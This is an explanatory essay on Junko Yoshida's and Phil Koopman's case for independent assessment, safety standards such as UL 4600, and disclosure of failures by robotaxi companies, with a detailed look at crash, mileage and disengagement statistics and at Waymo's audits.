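# Junko Yoshida's case for independent standards and transparency in autonomous-vehicle safety

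## Who Junko Yoshida is and what the argument claims

Junko Yoshida is a technology journalist who has covered the electronics industry since 1990. In 2026 much of that coverage concerns autonomous vehicles (AVs), which a computer drives, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Yoshida writes mainly about robotaxis, AVs that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. Robotaxi companies say their vehicles already drive more safely than people do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its vehicles have driven 270 million autonomous miles and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries as a result.

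Yoshida argues that the public cannot take a company's word that its autonomous vehicles are safe, so an independent party should assess them against agreed standards, and companies should disclose failures and answer for them. Yoshida makes part of this case alone and part with the safety engineer Phil Koopman, who also publishes separately on the subject, so attributing each claim takes some care.

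### From EE Times to "Phil & Junko on AV Safety"

Yoshida worked at a Japanese consumer electronics company for 11 years before becoming a journalist, then spent three decades at EE Times, a trade publication for electronics engineers. Yoshida started there as Tokyo correspondent, became bureau chief on the US West Coast and in Europe, and then editor-in-chief, according to a biography published by the Embedded Vision Summit, an engineering conference. InformationWeek's contributor profile, *Junko Yoshida*, lists cars among Yoshida's subjects, which ranged from consumer devices to Chinese chip plants.

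Yoshida's early articles on AV safety mostly report debates among engineers. Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, discussed the car industry's standard for guarding against malfunctions in electronics and software. She pointed out that a vehicle with compliant hardware and bug-free software could still fail on the road, so the standard's developers had started a second one for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Kurt Shuler, a marketing executive at the chip-technology company Arteris, told Yoshida that the second standard was useful and necessary but not sufficient.

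A year later, Yoshida (2020) counted nearly ten industry efforts to standardise AV safety. One was UL 4600, a voluntary standard that sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should cover. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman, who helped write the standard, explained it in the article. The argument about standards therefore goes back at least to 2019, though in those years Yoshida mostly reported other people's proposals.

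Yoshida also briefly addressed responsibility in the 2020 article, writing that when a highly automated car goes the wrong way down a one-way street, the carmaker is responsible and no longer the driver. By early 2026 the question looked less simple. Robotaxis could get advice from a remote assistant, a person outside the vehicle who helps when its software is unsure. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Yoshida asked whom a crash victim should sue if that advice is bad, and found no settled answer.

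Yoshida and Bolaji Ojo launched the Ojo-Yoshida Report in September 2021, with Yoshida as editor-in-chief and Ojo as publisher. Ojo complained at the launch that time pressure "forces reporters to take corporate claims at face value", which is close to what Yoshida now says about coverage of robotaxis. Koopman sat on the advisory board. Yoshida left around the turn of 2025. The Ojo-Yoshida Report (2024) named Mike Markowitz as the new editor-in-chief from 2 January 2025, and the publication became TechSplicit that May, as the marketing agency Napier (2025) noted. Yoshida has since written Junko's Tech Probe, a newsletter about car chips, radar and Chinese carmakers. Its tone towards company announcements is dry, and in May 2025 Yoshida called a statement by Waymo and Toyota about a preliminary agreement "content-free news".

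"Phil & Junko on AV Safety", a newsletter and podcast, began in early 2026. For most topics, Philip Koopman and Junko Yoshida each write an essay and record a conversation together, sometimes with a guest. In *Safety First with Peter Norton*, they talk with a historian of the slogan "safety first". According to GBH's profile *Philip Koopman*, Koopman is a consultant and faculty emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on AV safety for almost 30 years and originated the standard UL 4600. His role in creating a standard is relevant when the pair ask for conformance to standards.

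Some of Yoshida's vocabulary comes from Koopman. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats positive risk balance as a minimum, meaning that an AV should cause no more harm overall than human drivers would. Koopman also requires that AVs avoid risk hot spots, which are situations or groups of people for which risk is unacceptably high even though the average is low. Yoshida accepts both tests, and lists them with Koopman as conditions of acceptable safety in *Defining Safe Enough for AVs*. Yoshida expresses a version of this idea in the title of an article written in the summer of 2026 after an industry symposium in San Diego, "AV Is No Longer about Car Crashes. It's About Behaving".

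### What US rules ask of a computer driver

The US has no federal driving test for autonomous vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set performance requirements for brakes, lights, airbags, seat belts and other parts of a vehicle's design. It does not approve vehicles before they go on the road. Raviv and Dai explain in a legal article on AV compliance that manufacturers typically certify that their own vehicles comply, including autonomous ones. This is called self-certification.

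When a carmaker self-certifies a conventional car, it at least declares that the car meets specific requirements, such as one for braking. No equivalent requirement exists for the software that decides when an AV should brake. *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (Axios, January 2019) described this gap. It remained in the summer of 2026, when Koopman and Yoshida reported in *Mid-Summer News* that NHTSA was working to establish driving tests for AVs by 2028, based on what the agency calls "behavioral competencies". As of December 2026, a company can therefore comply with every federal standard without having passed any federal test of how its software drives. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Fortune (2024) that Europe and China already put AVs through basic third-party tests, and that a company confident enough for large-scale deployment should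 find such a test easy.

Existing vehicle standards were developed for human drivers, and NHTSA has widened the exceptions to them. In April 2025 the agency opened its AV exemption programme, previously limited to imported vehicles, to US-made ones, according to CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Adjusts Autonomous Vehicle Rules Ahead Of Tesla Robotaxi Rollout* (2025). Koopman and Yoshida reported that by the summer of 2026 NHTSA had also granted the robotaxi company Zoox an exemption to deploy vehicles without a steering wheel or other manual controls.

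States fill part of the gap, but unevenly. Koopman observed, in remarks collected by Carnegie Mellon University, that Tesla would need state-level approvals to expand its robotaxi network. California also requires companies that test AVs to report disengagements every year. These are events in which the automated system hands over control or a safety driver takes it. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) draws on those reports. State laws also differ on who counts as the driver. Susanna Gallun, an attorney and transport researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Yoshida that Texas treats the automated system as the operator, whereas an Alabama statute on commercial vehicles gives that status to a person operating the vehicle remotely.

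Once the vehicles are in service, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, under a Standing General Order issued in 2021. NHTSA collects these reports mainly to spot defects and enforce recalls. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the resulting database as the only national archive for tracking AV safety, but one that lacks the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates. Waymo volunteers its mileage, but other companies do not. Companies also decide much of what the public learns beyond the crash reports, as Axios' *Future of Mobility* pointed out shortly before Tesla's launch in Austin in 2025.

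All this would matter less if an inspector could tell whether the software drives properly by reading it. That is possible in principle with a conventional program, because engineers wrote down its rules, such as braking when the gap to the car ahead falls below a certain distance. A machine-learning system gets much of its behaviour from training. Engineers give it a very large number of examples with labels such as "pedestrian" or "tree", and training adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. An inspector who opens the trained system finds those numbers rather than a written rule such as "stop for a school bus".

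Testing helps, but no set of tests covers every situation. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes a car that behaves very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the angle of the sun has changed. Another example is phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the vehicle behind may hit it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) summarises one research team's conclusion that traditional automotive standards cannot deal with such black-box systems and that regulators need tools to monitor them throughout a vehicle's life.

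### The five rules

The first season of the joint newsletter ended in mid-2026 with a list. Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, say that a robotaxi company should:

1. Define "safe enough" broadly, so that it covers reckless or obstructive driving as well as crashes.
2. Earn trust by explaining incidents and tracking the fixes in public, instead of repeating slogans.
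3. Make clear which decisions belong to the computer and which to people.
4. Have a realistic plan for edge cases, rare situations for which the system's training was inadequate, because new ones will keep turning up.
5. Respect the limits of people as well as machines, both in Level 2 cars, where a person must supervise all the time, and in Level 4 vehicles, which drive without supervision within set limits but may still call on remote help.

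All five concern how companies should behave, and none involves an outside assessor. Yoshida and Koopman call for one only in the essay's closing paragraphs, where they write that "AVs face minimal technical and operational scrutiny". They say companies can deploy and expand in secrecy and have to account for themselves only after dramatic incidents. They add that any other industry would face far more regulatory oversight, independent assessment and compulsory conformance to standards before exposing the public to an immature life-critical technology.

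This is more accurate about the period before a launch than after it. Companies routinely file crash reports under the Standing General Order and disengagement reports in California, whether or not an incident has made the news. The pair's newsletters from the same summer also record a good deal of federal scrutiny. In *Weekly News*, Koopman and Yoshida discussed a Waymo recall over robotaxis that sped into freeway construction zones, and a few weeks later they passed on a blunt NHTSA letter about AVs that get in the way of emergency responders. Nearly all of this scrutiny, though, came after the vehicles were already carrying passengers. The essay also names no industry to support its broad claim about "any other industry."

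### The argument in steps

Yoshida has not set the argument out as a chain of premises. Assembled from the solo essays and the joint ones, it goes roughly like this:

1. Crash and injury rates per mile measure only part of safety, and there is not yet enough data to know how fatality rates will compare with those of human drivers. (Yoshida and Koopman)
2. Companies can put robotaxis on public roads with little outside scrutiny of how the vehicles drive. (Yoshida and Koopman)
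3. What companies say after an incident does not make up for this, because it seldom explains the cause or the remedy. (Yoshida alone, and later both)
4. The law does not settle who answers for a failure, least of all when a remote assistant had a part in it. (Yoshida alone, relying on Gallun)
5. People who share the road with a new life-critical technology are owed the safeguards that other industries provide. (Yoshida and Koopman)

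Yoshida therefore argues that independent assessors should evaluate the vehicles against agreed standards, and that companies should disclose failures and be held accountable for them, so that the public does not have to rely on a company's word.

The first four premises are factual claims. As evidence for the third, Yoshida's *AV Industry's Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire* describes a handful of incidents from April 2026, including a robotaxi swept away in a San Antonio flood and another that blocked traffic in Nashville. After each incident, the company involved said in some form that safety was its top priority. But these are statements to the press, and a company may tell NHTSA more in a recall filing.

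The fifth premise is a moral one, and the argument depends on it most. A person could accept the other four and still reject the conclusion, arguing that robotaxis already injure fewer people per mile and that any new hurdle would delay the benefit. Koopman notes that some proponents even speak of a moral imperative to deploy. Whether that reply works depends a good deal on the first premise, because the reply relies on the injury figures being sound.

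Yoshida does not oppose robotaxis as such. In their joint essay, Yoshida and Koopman present their rules as conditions for the vehicles' success, and write that AVs that need human help can still be useful and commercially viable. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found that robotaxis had fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, Koopman and Yoshida called the result encouraging but warned that safety involves more than injury crashes. In a solo essay, Yoshida grants that computers and people will both make mistakes. The most concrete restriction in that essay is a small one, that robotaxi companies whose cars have driven past stopped school buses should agree to pause during school hours, as the school district had asked.

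## What miles, disengagements and crash rates can show

Robotaxi companies and their regulators publish three main kinds of safety figure: disengagement counts from testing, total miles driven, and crashes per mile. Disengagement counts are close to useless for comparing companies. Total miles matter mainly as evidence about deaths, and so far they provide little. Crash rates are much better evidence, and they indicate that one company, Waymo, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

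### Disengagements

Under the California rules behind these reports, a takeover counts as a disengagement if the technology has failed or if safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. The company judges whether the second condition was met. One company may count every takeover by a nervous driver, while another may replay the event in simulation, conclude that the car would have handled it safely, and leave it out. Companies also test in different places, and a thousand miles on wide suburban roads give a car fewer chances to fail than a thousand miles in central San Francisco.

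Ranking companies by disengagement counts gives them a reason to intervene late. Suppose two companies test identical software for 100,000 miles each. The first tells its safety drivers to take over as soon as they feel uneasy and records 50 disengagements. The second tells them to wait until a collision looks likely and records five. The second company looks ten times better, although its testing put other road users at more risk.

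Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, reported no disengagements in about 580,000 test miles in 2023. California issues separate permits for testing with and without a safety driver. In tests with a driver, zero disengagements means that the driver made no takeover that Cruise considered necessary for safety, while in tests without one, nobody was in the car to take over. Neither result shows that the cars had a clean safety record. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that people might reasonably have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. In October of that year, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the company stopped driverless operations.

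This criticism of disengagement counts is general, not specifically Yoshida's. The five-rules essay by Yoshida and Koopman does not mention disengagements and focuses on collision statistics.

### Miles and deaths

Companies often cite high mileage as if it were proof of safety by itself. *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, an essay in the joint newsletter, dismisses such claims as "look at all them miles!" assertions. How many miles are enough depends on how rare the harm is. US drivers average about one death per 100 million miles, so, as Koopman (2023) noted, one should expect no deaths in 10 million miles of testing. Average human drivers would also cover that distance without a death about nine times out of ten.

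A short calculation gives the distance needed for a meaningful result. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

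Goswami (2026), in *Safety metrics and autonomous vehicle deployment*, cites a US baseline of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles from the research organisation RAND. The bound falls to that level when n is about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published this result in 2016, and added that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

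Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle, up to June 2026. That is about 1% short of 275 million, and the company says it drives millions of miles a week. But 275 million is enough only if there has been no fatal crash, and Waymo vehicles had been in at least two by the end of 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider. Waymo does not appear to have caused either death, but a like-for-like comparison has to count both, because the human average also includes deaths that a given driver did not cause.

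Each fatal crash raises the bound. For one crash, the probability of seeing at most one is e^(−rn)(1 + rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 4.74. For two crashes, the same method gives an rn of 6.30.

| Fatal crashes in n miles | 95% upper bound on the rate | Bound at 271.3 million miles (per 100 million) | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.10 | 275 million |
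| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.32 | 578 million |

With two fatal crashes, then, Waymo's true rate could still be about twice the national average. It could also be well below it.

The result also depends on the benchmark. The national figure counts deaths, whereas the Waymo figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and one death often involves two vehicles. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer match. In Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, a fleet with two fatal crashes would need only about 286 million miles to show a lower rate. This is probably too generous to Waymo, because human drivers do more of their driving on fast roads, where crashes are deadlier. Yoshida and Koopman write that the industry is still hundreds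 of millions of miles from knowing whether robotaxis save lives. They are right on the national benchmark but may be wrong on a local one. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate figure for them.

The calculation also assumes that one driver covered all those miles, but each new software release changes the driver. Yoshida and Koopman argue that major changes tend to invalidate earlier miles. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of its total, that splitting up the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. The first point holds up, because Waymo had driven only about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, so roughly four fifths of the total comes from the following 18 months.

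A pooled crash rate changes slowly. Waymo currently has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the pooled figure would rise only to about 0.69 over the next ten million miles. Waymo relies on tests before each release to catch a bad update. Its past miles are evidence that those tests have worked so far, but they are weaker than direct evidence about the next release.

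### Crash and injury rates

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so injury rates can be measured much more clearly over the same number of miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transport authority that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles. Each company had then driven about 5 million in the city. Koopman compared declaring victory at that point to getting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon. Waymo has since driven more than 250 million miles.

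Waymo calculates its crash rates by taking crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and dividing them by its own mileage. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its robotaxis drive most, since denser areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

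On that basis, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, or 82% fewer. Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deploys and 95% fewer crashes that cause a serious injury or death. Its advantage is smaller in some types of crash, such as front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, where Waymo has 48% fewer injury crashes.

A company that analyses its own safety has obvious reasons to choose favourable assumptions, but Waymo's main result does not depend on the most doubtful one, the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo's newer cars do not fully explain the gap either. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, which also compared its robotaxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found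 90% fewer bodily injury claims for the robotaxis.

Teoh and colleagues approached the reporting problem differently. They started with 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, then removed duplicates, events off public roads and others that did not qualify, which left 736 crashes. Three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and company name. If a safety driver had taken over just before impact to try to avoid the crash, they still counted the automated system as driving, which removes the advantage a late disengagement might otherwise give it.

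Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the comparison with human drivers covers Waymo alone. Its vehicles had 64 crashes that people might have reported over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own estimate.

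The IIHS study has limits. Judging a crash from a company's description is subjective, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions. The San Francisco benchmark included Oakland and other areas where Waymo did not operate. Some results rest on very few events. For example, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. Almost half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction.

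Koopman called Waymo's safety claims overstated in an online reply to a reader. That is hard to maintain for injury crashes now that the IIHS researchers have reached almost the same result as Waymo by another method. Koopman also wrote that Waymo's figures do not apply to other companies, and that point still holds.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or speeding. Teoh and colleagues agree that a low crash rate does not by itself make a vehicle "safe", and that it is legitimate to ask how AVs compare with how well people could drive. But Koopman's 2023 figures link 28% of fatal crashes to alcohol and 26% to speeding. If injury crashes followed the same pattern, leaving out the crashes linked to either would roughly halve the human rate, and Waymo's would still be well below it.

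### The cost of waiting

These results give advocates of fast deployment a serious argument. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people's illusions about their own driving are slowing the adoption of vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. If Waymo's estimates are right, every ten million miles that people drive in place of its robotaxis lead to about 31 more injury crashes. Forbes' *Self-Driving Teams Have Always Strived To Measure Safety* adds that each day of delay now also postpones the day when AVs are everywhere, so a utilitarian should tolerate some bad road manners while fleets are small.

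Critics sometimes answer by comparing road testing with drug trials. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author who says a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries would have been halted. But researchers also stop trials early when a treatment works so well that withholding it from the control group would be wrong, and an 82% reduction in injury crashes looks more like that case.

The harm from delay depends on what a requirement delays. The RAND report that Goswami cites found that even a 10% improvement on human drivers could justify earlier deployment, but only if the systems kept improving and regulation adapted to them. Companies could be required to publish their mileage without delaying any robotaxis, but a long approval process might keep robotaxis off the road, and any injuries they would have prevented in that time would count against the process.

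*Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, from the joint newsletter, accepts some of this reasoning and concedes that it would be hard to justify holding back robotaxis that were already 100 times safer than people. In their podcast on what is safe enough, Koopman and Yoshida discuss the further questions that arise below that level. Waymo's injury crash rate is between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate, and its serious crash rate is about a nineteenth. That record is impressive but short of 100 times safer, so those questions still apply.

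### Safety as behaviour

Yoshida's main objection to the crash comparison is that it leaves out much of what people mean by safe driving. "AV Is No Longer about Car Crashes. It's About Behaving" makes this point in its title, and Goswami also argues that road behaviour matters as much as crashes. Yoshida and Koopman note that British police guidance on dangerous, careless and inconsiderate driving includes braking unnecessarily, misusing lanes and going through a red light by mistake. A human driver can commit these offences without hitting anything, and no one would accept a good crash record as a defence. On this view, robotaxis that pass stopped school buses or block fire engines are driving unsafely even when nobody gets hurt.

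Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo vehicle, because police data on human drivers are limited in the same way. It therefore leaves out any harm caused when a robotaxi stops in the road and delays an ambulance, or makes two other cars collide.

Koopman makes the philosophical argument with a thought experiment in which every car in the United States becomes autonomous tomorrow and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. Each of the 10,000 is a child in a marked school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding AV that has just run a red light. The positive risk balance would be excellent, since 30,000 fewer people would die each year. Koopman expects the public to reject the outcome anyway, because the remaining risk forms a hot spot that falls on a vulnerable group and comes from reckless driving.

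The example shows that a lower death toll is not enough to make a technology acceptable to the public. It is less clear whether it also shows that deploying the technology would be wrong. A utilitarian could reply that 10,000 deaths are better than 40,000 whoever the victims are, and that the right response is to deploy the cars and fix the fault urgently. Koopman's stronger point is that nobody has to choose between the two, because a company can be required to meet several minimum standards at once, with a good score on one not making up for failing another. Once a vehicle meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

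Koopman stresses that the scenario is hypothetical, and the available data suggest that risk has not generally shifted onto people outside the car. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark and 86% fewer with cyclists. The IIHS data included only three cyclist crashes, too few to show whether the risk to cyclists was higher or lower. Neither analysis gives separate figures for children or school zones, so risk could still be higher there.

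Koopman and Yoshida list eight conditions for acceptable safety in the podcast. Crash statistics bear on only a few of them.

| Condition | What crash statistics show so far |
|---|---|
| As safe as a human driver overall, allowing for the car, driver and road | Strong support for Waymo on injuries; unsettled on deaths; no comparable figures for other companies |
| No reckless driving | Nothing, unless it leads to a crash |
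| No shifting of risk onto vulnerable people | Good news for pedestrians and cyclists as groups; nothing specific on children |
| No unreasonable risk, such as a defect that would justify a recall | Little, since a fleet with a low average can still have a dangerous defect |
| Conformance to standards | Nothing |
| No harm to others through side effects such as blocked fire engines | Nothing |
| Accountability for breaking road rules | Nothing |
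| Meeting the safety requirements of everyone affected | Part of the answer at most |

The last condition is the weakest because it does not specify who counts as affected or who sets the threshold. A determined opponent could therefore always claim that some requirement had not been met.

The criticism of robotaxis' behaviour also lacks the kind of evidence that Yoshida and Koopman rightly demand for deaths. Goswami reports that in Austin's public database, robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of the incidents recorded between July 2023 and June 2026. That is a share of incidents, not a rate per mile, and it comes with no figure for human drivers. The record shows that the problem exists, but not whether robotaxis behave worse than human drivers overall.

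## Independent standards and third-party assessment

In their podcast, Koopman and Yoshida include conformance to standards among the conditions for acceptable safety. To explain why, they ask whether listeners would fly on an aeroplane that failed to meet the aviation industry's own standards. The contrast with aviation is real and applies to conventional carmakers too, though their joint essay goes too far in claiming that "any other industry" would face independent assessment first. Writing alone, Koopman calls the car industry unique because, in practice, nobody expects its vehicles to conform to the industry's own safety standards. Robotaxi companies inherited this arrangement, which was easier to defend when every car had a licensed driver who could brake if the software made a mistake.

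The joint essay does not specify who should assess robotaxis, against which standard, or whether a bad result should stop a launch. Koopman's solo proposals are more specific. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he asked Congress to require AV makers to conform to five published standards: UL 4600 and four others covering malfunctions, hazards that arise without a malfunction, cybersecurity and road testing. Companies would certify their own conformance, with regulators, independent assessors and the courts as checks on them. The government would not have to approve each vehicle before launch, so objections to government approval do not apply to this proposal.

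Yoshida was writing about UL 4600 before UL had finished it. Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues (2019) cite Yoshida's April 2019 EE Times article, "UL Takes Autonomy Standards Plunge". In the 2020 survey of AV standards, Yoshida described UL 4600's 32-member voting panel, which included AV developers, insurers and government agencies, but did not call for third-party review. Jack Weast of Intel gave Yoshida a practical reason for agreed standards, saying that companies that cannot agree on a safe distance between cars will struggle to convince regulators that their vehicles are safe.

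### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim about the vehicle. Engineers break that claim into smaller ones that together would make it true, and attach evidence to each. An assessor then looks for gaps. In a presentation reported by UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, Koopman gave the example of a car that avoids pedestrians by steering around those it detects, or by stopping if it cannot.

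Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi stops for every school bus that is letting children on or off. Its safety case might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Assessor's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a school bus and its flashing lights | Results from recorded and staged encounters | Did the tests include heavy rain, low sun and a bus half hidden by a truck? |
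| The software applies the right traffic rule | Tests on each type of road in the service area | What happens on divided roads, where the rule for oncoming traffic may differ? |
| The car stops in time and stays stopped | Track tests at a range of speeds | Does it move off if the lights disappear from view for a second? |
| A remote assistant cannot send the car past the bus by mistake | Software design, training records and drills | Can the assistant see the lights clearly on the video feed? |

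The assessor also has to judge how much the evidence proves. If the company stages 300 encounters and the car stops every time, the calculation used earlier for fatal crashes gives an upper bound of 3/300, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 500 stopped buses each school day would illegally pass five of them. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure, far too many to stage with real buses. The company would probably turn to simulation, and the assessor should then ask for evidence that the car behaves the same way in the simulator as on the road.

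If a robotaxi later drives past a stopped bus, as some have, the claim is false as written. The company has to find out which part of the argument failed, fix the fault and collect new evidence on the revised software. The third edition of UL 4600, published in 2023, added requirements for the safety case after an incident.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 requires a safety case to cover topics including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the vehicle's whole life cycle. The standard also contains long lists of hazards and situations for engineers to consider. The lists are deliberately incomplete, and design teams have to add whatever else matters for their vehicle and the places where it drives.

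UL states that the standard contains no performance criteria and does not set acceptable levels of risk. In principle, one company could conform with a safety case that its cars stop for 99% of school buses, and another with a safety case for 99.99%, provided that each justified its figure. The standard's scope, as given in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

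To establish conformance with UL 4600, a company audits itself and gets an independent assessment. It receives no certificate and need not announce the result. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology, for *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". This complicates Yoshida's argument, because a company could conform fully and the public would still have to take its word for it. Requiring conformance would do little for public trust unless companies also had to publish something.

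Regulators also could not adopt UL 4600 as written. In the newsletter *Autonomous System Safety* in May 2025, Koopman proposed ways to make the standard "objective and repeatable for regulatory use", which suggests that two assessors might currently reach different conclusions about the same vehicle.

### Who counts as independent

An independent assessment is a safety review by people whose jobs and pay do not depend on the product being approved. Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, explains why this is hard to achieve inside a company. He imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, gets a large bonus if the robotaxi launches on time. The boss threatens to fire the assessor and ruin their reputation if they refuse to approve it. Managers higher up are under similar pressure, including a chief executive whose next round of funding depends on the launch. Even an honest assessor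 may give in. Koopman admits that he included so many pressures for effect, and that a few of them would probably be enough.

The car industry's standard on malfunctions, ISO 26262, grades independence by position in the company. At the lowest levels, the reviewer only has to be a different person from the one who did the work. The next level requires someone from another team, and the highest requires someone from another department. Koopman objects that a person in another department may still hold stock options that become worthless if the launch is late. He proposes a test based on incentives instead. Reviewers must be technically competent and have no substantial reason to favour one answer over the other. An outside consultant can fail this test too, for example by helping a company prepare for an assessment and then carrying it out.

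UL 4600 allows the assessor to be an employee, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. He writes that the standard requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, and that for life-critical systems an external body must accredit their independence. These rules matter less if managers can ignore the verdict, so Koopman wants companies to make a favourable assessment a condition of release, which would turn the pressure to launch on time into pressure to pass the assessment.

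US regulators let Boeing employees do much of the approval work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. This supports Koopman's concern about in-house assessors. It also weakens the comparison with aeroplanes, because an industry can have compulsory standards and government approval and still leave the checking to the manufacturer's employees.

### Waymo's audits

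In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had completed two audits. The first examined how Waymo manages its safety case, including how staff formulate claims and identify evidence for them. The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed employees to check that staff followed those policies. They assessed Waymo against ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases, and a guide to assessing safety cases from the AVSC, an industry consortium. The second audit assessed remote assistance against another AVSC guide and included a site visit of several days. Waymo said that both programmes met the guidance, but did not mention UL 4600.

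Waymo published a blog post about the audits but not the auditors' reports. Waymo did not disclose in the post who paid for the audits, but it probably paid for them itself, as companies normally do for audits of this kind. That alone does not discredit the result, since listed companies also pay their financial auditors. The secrecy is a bigger problem, because the public cannot see what the auditors criticised, what Waymo had to correct, or whether a bad result would have affected its service.

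The audits also covered Waymo's procedures rather than its cars' driving. An auditor can confirm that Waymo has a sound way of writing a claim about school buses, gathering evidence and approving the result, without checking that the cars stop. When Waymo announced the audits, it was already under investigation over a robotaxi that had failed to stop for a school bus. That incident doesn't prove the procedures were unsound, because good procedures reduce errors without eliminating them. Auditing procedures is also useful because Waymo changes its software often. A certificate for one version's driving would soon be out of date, whereas a good procedure for checking changes also applies to the next version.

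Gatik, which operates driverless delivery trucks, came closer to what Yoshida and Koopman want. Tech Brew (2024) reported that it hired TÜV SÜD and Edge Case Research, a risk-management company, to assess whether it had met all the requirements of its safety case. Gatik also made the launch of large-scale driverless operations conditional on satisfying the assessors. According to The Logic, it gave auditors full access to its system. At least one company has therefore found this kind of review compatible with its business. Yoshida's 2020 article identified Koopman as Edge Case Research's chief technology officer. Compulsory assessment would bring such firms more work, which is relevant when weighing Koopman's advice.

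### The case against compulsory approval

Some proposals would make outside review a condition of deployment. In 2019 Axios published a proposal for a certification programme with objective criteria, simulations, road tests and third-party review. The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) has 34 questions for regulators to ask companies, including whether qualified independent auditors have approved the safety case.

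One objection is that the standards are not ready. An essay published by the Gray Center (2025), whose author works for the AV company Nuro but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that government approval of vehicle designs is slow and that foreign standards for AVs remain largely untested. The objection has some merit, since the engineering paper *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) finds the car industry's older standards insufficient for highly automated vehicles and uses two newer ones to fill the gap. But an immature standard is a better reason not to treat conformance as proof of safety than to forgo assessment, because an assessor can still notice gaps in testing, such as a company never having tested its cars with school buses in the rain.

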